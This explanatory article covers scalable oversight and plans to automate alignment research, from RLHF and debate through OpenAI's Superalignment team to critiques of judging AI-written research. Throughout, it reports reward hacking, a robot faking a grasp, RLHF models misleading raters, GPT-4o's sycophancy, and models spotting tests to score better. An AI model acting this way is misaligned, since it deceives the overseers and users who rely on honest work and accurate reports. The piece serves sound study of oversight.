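# Scalable oversight as a prerequisite for automating alignment research

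## What are scalable oversight and automated alignment research?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and how to check whether they do. Several AI developers want AI systems to take over much of this research. People often struggle to judge alignment research, so the plan requires a way to tell good AI-written results from bad ones. Scalable oversight researchers are trying to develop such methods.

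### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. The reward is easy to define for a board game, but nobody knows how to define one for being helpful, so developers derive it from people's judgements.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on joint work with DeepMind, describes an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simulated robot began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The software worked out a reward function that best explained the person's choices, and the robot practised against that function while the person continued to compare new clips. About 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of the person's time, produced a backflip.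 The engineers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a clumsier backflip. Developers use the same method for language models: people compare answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to score well with the reward model.

This procedure rewards whatever the rater approves of. Approval is a fair guide to quality if the rater can see whether the work is good, but otherwise the rater rewards whatever looks right. In the 2017 work, for example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with the problem by drawing thick lines in the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

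Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check, and users' clicks can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

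The best-known experiment measuring the effect is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, raters approved more of the model's work (by 14.3 percentage points for programs) although it was hardly more often correct, and they accepted wrong answers and wrong programs far more readily. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that it had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have known the answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. They repaired one of the three set-ups, using a newer language model, and accuracy rose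 from 49% to 72% during training, but they did not repeat the part with human raters. Their work casts doubt on the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF, though they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented scalable oversight as the problem of training a system when thorough evaluation takes too long to do for every example. It used the example of a robot that cleans offices. The developers would like the robot to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has that much time for every training example. They rely instead on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper suggested combining a few thorough inspections with many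 quick checks, and having the robot learn when the quick checks are trustworthy.

In that example the user could judge the work, given time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to provide supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including in harder cases where a model has knowledge that its overseers lack or is trying to mislead them. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction, classifying raters' mistakes from haste or inattention as a tractable problem and people's inability to evaluate difficult work, even with full information and plenty of time, as a fundamental one. Spending more time on checking would help much less with the second problem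 than with the first.

Three proposals from 2018 recur throughout the literature:

- In debate, the proposal of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.
- In recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, put forward, people train an AI system on a narrow task, use its help to evaluate and train a more capable system, and repeat.
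- In iterated amplification, described by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up among copies of the current AI system, which then learns to produce the team's answers on its own.

Recursive reward modelling rests on the stated assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues gave research as one example, in which one AI system would run experiments and write a paper, and another would help people check that the experiments were sound and that the paper reported them accurately. They noted that peer reviewers routinely do this for papers that took great skill to write. They left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the next system it helps to train.

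Researchers can test such methods before superhuman systems exist. In a "sandwiching" experiment, they pick a task that a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with known answers in place of experts. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed. With the assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions and five people per task, and the reported results leave out the best performer in each group, who did better than the model even without help.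 Later findings are less uniform. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains from debate for human judges but, in most settings, none for AI judges weaker than the debaters.

### Verifiable rewards, crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Much training involves no human opinion. Christiano and colleagues sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. A few lines of code can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a car is driving well. Neither a program nor a person can supply a good signal for designing a city's transit system, except perhaps by waiting years to see how it performs.

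A verifiable reward is a signal from an automatic check. The check might be a unit test, which runs a piece of code on a sample input and compares the output with the right one, or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Such checks are cheap to run and can't be influenced by flattery, but they cover only what their designers thought to include. Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded a model in their programming experiment for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed every test the raters devised. This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

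The available signal depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts agree on whether an attempt meets them. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is most of the coding for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do about what a research paper implies.

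Fuzzy tasks can be easy to supervise. It is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people know one when they see it, and their answers make good training data. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A developer can reduce the effect of scattered mistakes by hiring more raters and averaging their answers, but when raters all lean the same way, adding more of them only reinforces the error in the model.

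### Weak-to-strong supervision

Leike, in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), named two broad ways to train AI on tasks for which nobody has the right answers: scalable oversight and generalization. Generalization means training the model where supervision is good and relying on what it learns there to carry over.

To study how far a model can outgrow its supervisor, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small AI model play the part of the human. They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, errors included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Training a stronger model using only a weaker model's labels is called weak-to-strong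 supervision, and its usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the large model gets 80% after training on correct answers, and some method of training on the weak labels brings the large model to 75%. The method has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers. PGR is negative if the large model does worse than its supervisor.

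On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions. It recovered much less when predicting which chat answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues also warned that the analogy is imperfect. A future model may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so may copy them more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of human-level work on these tasks, which may have made its knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

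Calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, because all three scores are measured against them. Researchers can therefore use it in laboratory experiments, but not in the situation those experiments are meant to represent, where people supervise a system on questions they cannot answer.

### What it means to automate research

A project on whether a new model admits its own mistakes begins with someone choosing that question over others. An AI system that made this choice would be steering a whole field's effort. Someone then designs the experiment by creating situations in which the model errs and has a chance to admit it, and choosing a measure of how often it does. An AI system that designed the experiment would decide what counts as honesty in the study, and a flaw in the measure would affect all later work that relies on it.

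Coding the experiment is the easiest stage to check, because tests catch many faults. Running it mostly takes labour and computing time, though someone still has to decide which failed runs to repeat and when to stop. Interpreting the results is again hard to check, since a model that confessed in 95% of cases may be honest or may have recognised a test. Finally, someone combines this study with dozens of others to judge whether the model is safe to use. If an AI system did this, it would be writing the document on which a company bases its decision.

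The boundaries between these stages are not sharp. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks which look crisp involve many small judgement calls. For example, an AI system that searches another model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present what it found.

How much checking is left to people depends on how far the automation goes. An AI assistant does tasks that a researcher has specified, such as writing a script, and the researcher can check each one. An expert-level AI researcher takes a question and returns a finding, so people review its conclusions but see little of the work behind them. Leike argues that such a system could work on the harder problem of aligning its successors, even if it were only slightly more capable than people and aligned just well enough for them to trust its research. In a full handover,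 AI systems take primary responsibility for the research. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that ends in a full handover once AI agents outperform people at every relevant task. In the late stages of that plan, before the handover, people already do little more than set broad directions and read reports, much like a funding body.

Existing systems can do much of the work in a research project while people choose the problem and decide how to score the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a team of automated alignment researchers (AARs) at Anthropic, which are AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little human direction. The agents worked in parallel and shared findings and code. People had chosen the problem (weak-to-strong supervision), the data and the score (performance gap recovered, or PGR). The paper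 calls this problem outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can score the results, and says that most alignment research today is not.

The rest of the field has no such score. Leike described the difficulty as having to judge, without an answer key, whether a piece of work is good alignment research. He expects people to find this easier than doing the research themselves, and AI assistance to make it easier still. But the assistants are AI systems too, so their advice also needs checking.

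## How did the two research programs become one plan?

Scalable oversight began as a way to train AI systems for difficult work of any kind. In 2022 Jan Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI proposed using it to train AI systems for alignment research, so that those systems could help people align more capable ones. A year later OpenAI set up a team to carry out the plan within four years.

### Oversight as a way to train useful systems

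The three proposals of 2018 (debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling) all dealt with tasks that people cannot judge directly. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. They wanted a training signal for such tasks partly so that AI systems could learn to do them. They also worried that without one, developers would fall back on easier measures, such as users' reported satisfaction, which a system could learn to manipulate.

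Irving and colleagues also hoped that debate would produce AI systems about as capable as those trained with no safety measures, since developers might not use the method otherwise. Their proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. They left this claim to be tested in experiments, and worried that human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear.

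The first experiments used tasks far simpler than research. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five computing puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the questions. The AI system learned the puzzles almost as quickly as when it was trained on the right answers. But they pointed out that the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real tasks in the same way.

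Two ideas in the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling reappeared in the later plan. Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, said they were aiming for a "minimal viable product", the simplest version that is good enough to use. They wanted enough trust to say confidently that new systems were more aligned than current ones, and did not expect to solve every safety problem.

They also compared their method to mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that each case leads to the next. Similarly, if the first AI assistant is aligned, and each assistant helps people align the next without the errors growing, then the whole series is aligned. They treated AI-written research as one hard task among others, such as training a system to write a fantasy novel.

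### The alignment MVP

By 2022 Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI and no longer thought that people had to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he recalled that he used to look for a once-and-for-all solution, which nobody knew how to find. His more modest goal was now a minimal viable product for alignment, or alignment MVP, an AI system able to do alignment research about as well as human experts and trustworthy enough for people to use its results. It could then help with the rest of the problem. *Bootstrapped Alignment*, an online post that other writers were citing by March 2021, had already set out a version of this idea.

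Large language models had changed Leike's mind. They learn a lot about human values from human writing, and he found them surprisingly easy to train to behave better. Alignment research also consists largely of reading and writing text, including code. The field was short of skilled people, and if AI systems could do this research, a company could get more of it done by buying more computing power.

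OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, turned this into a plan with three parts:

1. Train AI systems using human feedback. OpenAI had already done this with InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. People preferred it to a model 100 times larger that had not had this training.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate AI work. For example, OpenAI had a model that summarised the chapters of a book, so that a person who had not read it could judge a summary of the whole.
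3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

The second part joins scalable oversight to automated research. OpenAI did not expect people to find all the flaws in a scientific paper without help, so people would need AI assistance to train an AI researcher and check its work. OpenAI believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with such assistance. Critics dispute this. OpenAI's researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing the AI systems' research, until those systems did almost all of the remaining intellectual work.

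OpenAI also listed ways the plan could fail. AI assistants might amplify their own subtle biases or weaknesses. Lessons from models like InstructGPT might not apply to much more capable systems. The least capable system that could help with alignment research might also be too dangerous to use unless it was already properly aligned, in which case AI systems would not help much with alignment.

Leike thought an alignment MVP would be easier to align than a general-purpose system. It would need to be good at only a few things, and it would not need long-term goals or a lasting memory. Developers could keep it off the internet. It also would not have to compete with commercial products, so developers could accept a slow or expensive system if that made it safer.

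However, he wanted stricter standards in one respect, and wrote that people should discard any of the system's work that they could not rigorously evaluate. This was because the system's research would presumably influence how developers built the next generation of AI, which would give a misaligned system a way to gain power over people.

### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. It would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it with large amounts of computing power. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

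The announcement covered four kinds of research:

- Scalable oversight would supply a training signal for the automated researcher.
- Work on generalization would study how a model's training carries over to tasks that nobody can supervise.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would help to check whether the training had worked. Automated tools would search the model's internals for signs of trouble, and other tools would search its behaviour.
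- In adversarial testing, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to find out whether its methods could detect them.

In 2022 Leike wanted to rely on generalization as little as possible, because a developer who stops evaluating a system's work cannot tell when generalization fails. Generalization had become more important by 2023. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview that year on the AI risk research podcast AXRP, he described a new effort, led by Collin Burns, to understand generalization well enough to use it. The weak-to-strong experiments came out of this work.

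Leike distinguished methods for training a system from methods for checking it. If developers train a system to pass a particular test, passing it no longer shows much. He suggested training one model with scalable oversight and another with generalization methods, then looking for important differences between their answers. The comparison would be most informative if the two methods tended to fail in different ways.

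He also gave a rough timetable. After two years, the team should know which methods it would use to align the automated researcher. After three, the researcher should be mostly built, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. This depended on a capable enough model, which the team did not have yet. Leike and his colleagues had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

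The team had about 20 people at the time, and Leike thought it unlikely to grow beyond 100. Most of the growth would come from running more AI researchers, so the pledge of computing power was very important to the plan. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that the pledged 20% included machines OpenAI had ordered as well as those it already had. Other teams could also use some of it for alignment work. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured by mid-2023, it could become a much smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more.

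### Automating one task at a time

Leike told AXRP that he expected AI systems to take over one type of task after another, rather than replace researchers one by one, while people worked on whatever was left. Some of these tasks, such as coding and running experiments, are common to all machine learning research, and he expected other people to automate them anyway. The Superalignment team would focus on tasks more specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight. He acknowledged that experts often disagree about such decisions.

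He wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. The last few percent make a large difference if all tasks take a person equally long and people's time is the only limit. If AI systems do 90% of the tasks, the same people can complete ten times as much research. At 99% they can complete 100 times as much, and at 99.9%, 1,000 times. But if people had to check each task carefully, and the check took a tenth as long as doing the task, the gain would be limited to a factor of ten.

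Each task could be quite small, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting further experiments. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that a good suggestion requires a view of the whole problem. Leike answered that people could include the broader goals in their instructions and could train the system by judging whether a suggestion looked promising, without waiting to see how the project turned out. This would make training much faster, but the team would still need scalable oversight for cases where people's first impressions are wrong.

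### The bootstrapping argument

Leike told 80,000 Hours that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive today could work it out. He thought that people could avoid having to solve that problem directly. They could align a system about as smart as themselves and have it help with the next one. The argument has four steps, and each depends on someone being able to check something:

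1. People align a system roughly as capable as the best human alignment researchers. To do this, they have to judge its research well enough to train it, and to distinguish a system that wants to help from one that only pretends to.
2. The system works out how to align its successor. Leike reasoned that if human researchers can solve this problem, a system as smart as they are should be able to solve it too. Someone still has to check that its solution works.
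3. Developers use the solution to align the successor. They go on only if they are confident that the successor is aligned enough to do alignment research itself, so their tests have to be reliable for a more capable system than before.
4. The successor does the same for the system after it, and so on up to superintelligence. At every stage people have to notice any serious mistake before the next system inherits it.

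Starting with a human-level system makes the first step easier, because it would have fewer ways to deceive its overseers than a superintelligent one. Leike still expected people to miss flaws, noting that fake research by human scientists has sometimes gone undetected for decades. After the first round, people have to judge work by systems smarter than themselves, and they depend on earlier AI systems to help them do it.

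Small risks could add up over many rounds. If each round had a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, all ten of ten rounds would succeed only about 60% of the time. But the rounds would not be independent, because a hidden fault in one system could make later failures more likely, while better alignment methods could make them less likely. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that checking will improve at least as fast as the systems. Leike hoped that the AI researchers would eventually provide one, perhaps by developing learning methods with mathematical guarantees.

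### Early objections and replies

One objection was that any AI system capable of useful alignment research would already be too dangerous to run. Leike associated this view with people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argued that good alignment research requires a general ability to plan how to reach a goal, and that a system with this ability could use it to seek power. Leike thought much weaker systems would be useful. He gave the example of a program that writes mathematical proofs, which another program can check automatically. The example shows that some safe assistance is possible, but most alignment research does not consist of formal proofs.

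Others pointed out that alignment research is very similar to ordinary machine learning research. A system that can do one can probably do the other, so it might also speed up the development of more capable and more dangerous AI. Leike replied that people would automate machine learning research whatever his team did, and that automation would at least let a company move computing power to alignment whenever its methods were inadequate. He later told AXRP that alignment would gain more from automation because it started with far fewer researchers.

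These replies explain how a company could make alignment research keep up, but they give little reason to think it would. A company under commercial pressure could use the same computing power to build a better product. One reader of Leike's 2022 post worried that alignment would always lag behind capabilities and that developers would eventually lose control of their systems. On AXRP, Leike described a company that could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing a model while a few experts were still unsure whether the model was safe. He thought the best protection was to become very good at measuring how aligned a system is.

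Another concern was that a system might learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, and pursue it in situations that had not come up in training. In 2022 Leike had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this in language models. He suggested that developers could detect the problem and retrain the system if they could reliably evaluate its behaviour in the new situations, so his solution depended on scalable oversight working.

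Filan questioned that assumption. The developers might accidentally train an AI assistant to write criticisms that merely sound good to people, then use it to help train the next assistant, which might become even better at sounding good. Leike agreed that this was an important concern and proposed measuring the danger by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it took to get it past the team's oversight methods. The experiment could reveal weaknesses, but a model that became deceptive on its own might behave differently from one trained to deceive.

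Leike was still optimistic, putting the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market where the chance stood at 15%, though Leike noted that the market was about succeeding within four years. Much of Leike's optimism came from how well human feedback had worked on language models. He had written in 2022 that this was success on "easy mode", with systems that were not yet smarter than people. He later used the same phrase in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, saying that models still were not really superhuman.

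### The end of the team

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a planned four years, as Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month and went on to lead its Alignment Science team. According to Longterm Wiki, his research interests include scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment researchers.

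## Why is alignment research hard to check?

The 2022 plan by Leike and his colleagues relies on alignment research being much easier for people to judge than to do. Most critics accept that this is true of some research, but they doubt that it is true of the most important work, or that being easier to judge is enough when one mistake could be catastrophic.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

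In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that judging is easier than doing in many areas of life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Computer science has a precise version of the idea. For a large class of problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most computer scientists believe finding one can take far longer.

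Leike's evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which once sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed 62.5% of the time, because both would have rejected most papers. Reviewers who share a mistaken idea will also agree. Leike estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. He claimed only that judging a NeurIPS paper is easier than writing one that gets accepted, and left open whether such papers advance science.

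Leike also listed exceptions. Shoppers cannot tell whether a food supplement contains what the label promises without laboratory equipment, so poor products often flood the market. Code is harder to judge if the reviewer can't run it for fear of what it might do. In that case, Leike thought, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than reviewing it.

The main objection appeared in a 2022 forum thread about his plan, *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*. One reader wrote that if developers train an AI system to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also reward proposals that "fool the human reviewer". Another reader illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible texts are alignment proposals that would convince a reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, then a convincing proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working.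 Choosing the most convincing proposals doesn't help, so something other than the reviewer's approval has to steer the system towards proposals that work.

A defender of the plan replied that this argument would count equally against human researchers, whose proposals also have to convince people. The critic answered that a human researcher can trust the reasoning behind a proposal and explain it to others, but an AI system may reason so differently from people that it would find it easier to make up a human-sounding explanation than to reason as people do. The defender thought the outcome depends on how thorough the review is. Reviewers are easier to fool when the review is short, but when informed critics have plenty of time to look for flaws, good work soon becomes the easier way to pass.

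In the thread, Leike separated two claims. The strong claim is that people without help can reject every bad alignment proposal. If so, ordinary human feedback would be enough to train an AI researcher, but Leike thought the claim was probably false. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can write them with the same assistance. He was fairly optimistic about this one.

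He added that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because an AI system can always write more. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer who approves 90% of the sound proposals and 5% of the others will approve 9 sound ones and about 50 unsound ones. A stricter reviewer who approves only half of the sound proposals, but just one in 10,000 of the others, will approve 5 sound ones and usually no unsound ones. Both reviewers spend far less effort than it would take to write the proposals, but only the stricter one's approvals can be relied on.

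Leike also argued that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, human researchers would be stuck too, since anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince others. A reader of the thread thought people were more likely to be convinced too easily, by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The reader gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent far more effort, perhaps ten times as much, learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand than designing AES itself. Alignment researchers may still have most of the equivalent learning ahead of them.

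In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the goods in his house have faults he failed to notice when he bought them. For example, a chair may seem comfortable in the shop but give its owner a sore neck months later. Several readers objected that trying out a chair is still easier than making one. Wentworth replied that a single property is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it and they can't easily check it. Both sides can be right. A company saves labour if judging research is easier than doing it, but it can use the research safely only if its judgements are also reliable.

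### Three kinds of alignment research

Those judgements are more reliable for some kinds of research than for others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

The easiest kind of research to check has been called "number-go-up" research, because a precise score shows whether the work has succeeded. Some alignment research is like this. For example, researchers working on weak-to-strong supervision can try to raise a metric called "performance gap recovered".

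"Normal science" has no single score, but experiments and mathematics constrain people's conclusions. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, try it on different models, and test the predictions of any proposed explanation. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating such work because people have a good record of doing so in physics and biology. AI researchers also have some advantages over other scientists, because they can look inside the models they study and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

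"Conceptual research" is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy. In alignment, it includes working out which dangers to expect from future systems and making the overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith also counts the original 2018 proposal for debate, which nobody could usefully test at the time. He classifies research by whether it can be tested when someone has to rely on it, however creative it is. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

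People have a much weaker record of settling conceptual questions than experimental ones. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so a company that wanted an AI system to match the best experts would first have to decide who those experts are. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do a lot of experimental work first, partly to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

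A single project can include all three kinds of work. If an AI agent finds a method that raises the performance gap recovered from 0.5 to 0.9, anyone with the data can check the number. Finding out why the method works is normal science. The company also has to decide whether the result applies to people supervising a system much smarter than themselves, and no experiment can yet settle that.

### Judging the work and judging its source

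People rarely judge work on its contents alone. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, but most other people would have to rely on its writers' reputation and on whether experts had reviewed it.

The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. That is a good reason only if the suspect could not have invented such a story, so the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little.

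A researcher usually has good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, so a fairly light check of their work may be enough. There is less reason to assume this of an AI system trained to earn approval. Developers can look for evidence by testing the system on problems with known answers or by studying its internals.

Many AI systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives reviewers more to examine. For the *GPT-5.5* system card (the safety report that comes with a model), OpenAI tested whether the model could alter its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. It succeeded only 0.2% of the time when the reasoning was 50,000 characters long, so it would probably also struggle to disguise its reasoning from a reviewer.

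A model's written reasoning can leave out influences on its answer without any attempt to hide them. In some of OpenAI's medical tests, GPT-5.5 treated a patient's own diagnosis warily in its reasoning and did not cite it as evidence. An automated monitor concluded that the patient's opinion had played no part, but the model chose that diagnosis more often when the patient had suggested it.

### The test that nobody can safely run

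In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin argues that alignment researchers may not be able to find out whether they judged an idea correctly. In most fields, people eventually find this out.

His argument starts from a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Trying it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. The most direct test of an alignment method would be to use it to build a superintelligent system and then release that system. If the method failed, there might be no chance to try again.

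Research that makes AI more capable can be tested more safely than alignment research. A company that wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally let it try to raise the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but a failure would usually be survivable. Nobody can be sure in advance that a capabilities research idea is good, but a good one eventually leads to better scores on capability tests. Griffin claims only that developers can measure progress in capabilities without much danger, not that more capable systems are safe. If alignment research remains harder to test safely, AI systems could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, even if alignment is solvable.

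Griffin thinks the outcome depends on whether researchers can find alignment tests that are both fairly safe and fairly direct. People disagree about this partly because they have different views on how much experiments on today's models reveal about superhuman ones, and on whether AI will improve gradually or in sudden jumps. Leike expects gradual progress to help. He told Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". This works well for problems that first appear in a mild form, but less well for a problem that arises only once a system is capable enough to escape human control, because earlier models would show few signs of it.

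Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point using the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Physics recovered because being wrong for decades did little harm. But a company that wrongly concludes that its next model is safe might release it before anyone finds the mistake.

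### When the code is right and the conclusion is wrong

Alignment researchers cannot run the decisive test, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to decide what the results imply about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues consider this decision, along with combining many results into one verdict on safety, among the most important hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks in alignment, the kind on which people are systematically wrong.

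An experiment can pass every ordinary check and still mislead. In a made-up example, a company asks an AI agent whether a new training method makes a model more honest. The agent writes 1,000 scenarios in which the model makes a mistake and then has a chance to admit it. The model admits 70% of its mistakes before the training and 95% afterwards. The code has no bugs, and a second team that reruns the experiment gets the same numbers. The agent concludes that the method made the model much more honest.

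That conclusion doesn't follow, because the training may have taught the model to recognise tests. Suppose that the trained model takes 80% of the scenarios for tests and admits every mistake in them, but admits only 75% of its mistakes in the rest. Its overall score is then

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%.

In ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, the model would admit about 75% of its mistakes. If it behaved the same way in tests and in ordinary use before the training, the real improvement is about 5 percentage points, compared with the 25 measured in the experiment.

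A reviewer who suspects that a model knew it was being tested could search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to Forkast, a news site, the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or may just mention them less. Different measures can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an online commentary, reports that Anthropic's new model appeared more aware of tests than recent models on one measure and less aware on another. Anthropic seemed confident that the second result was wrong, but reviewing the code would not have settled the matter.

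### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers draw wrong conclusions from good experiments too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why such errors may be harder to find in work by AI systems:

- Developers train AI systems on people's approval. Training removes the mistakes that people notice, so the ones that remain are mostly those they miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would give the test away to the model taking it.
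- Agents that share a model, training data and training methods tend to make the same mistakes, so one agent's agreement with another may mean little.
- AI systems can produce much more research than people can read carefully. Reviewers in a hurry miss more errors, and nobody may notice that dozens of studies depend on the same assumption.
- Aligning a superintelligent system may require arguments that people cannot follow at all.

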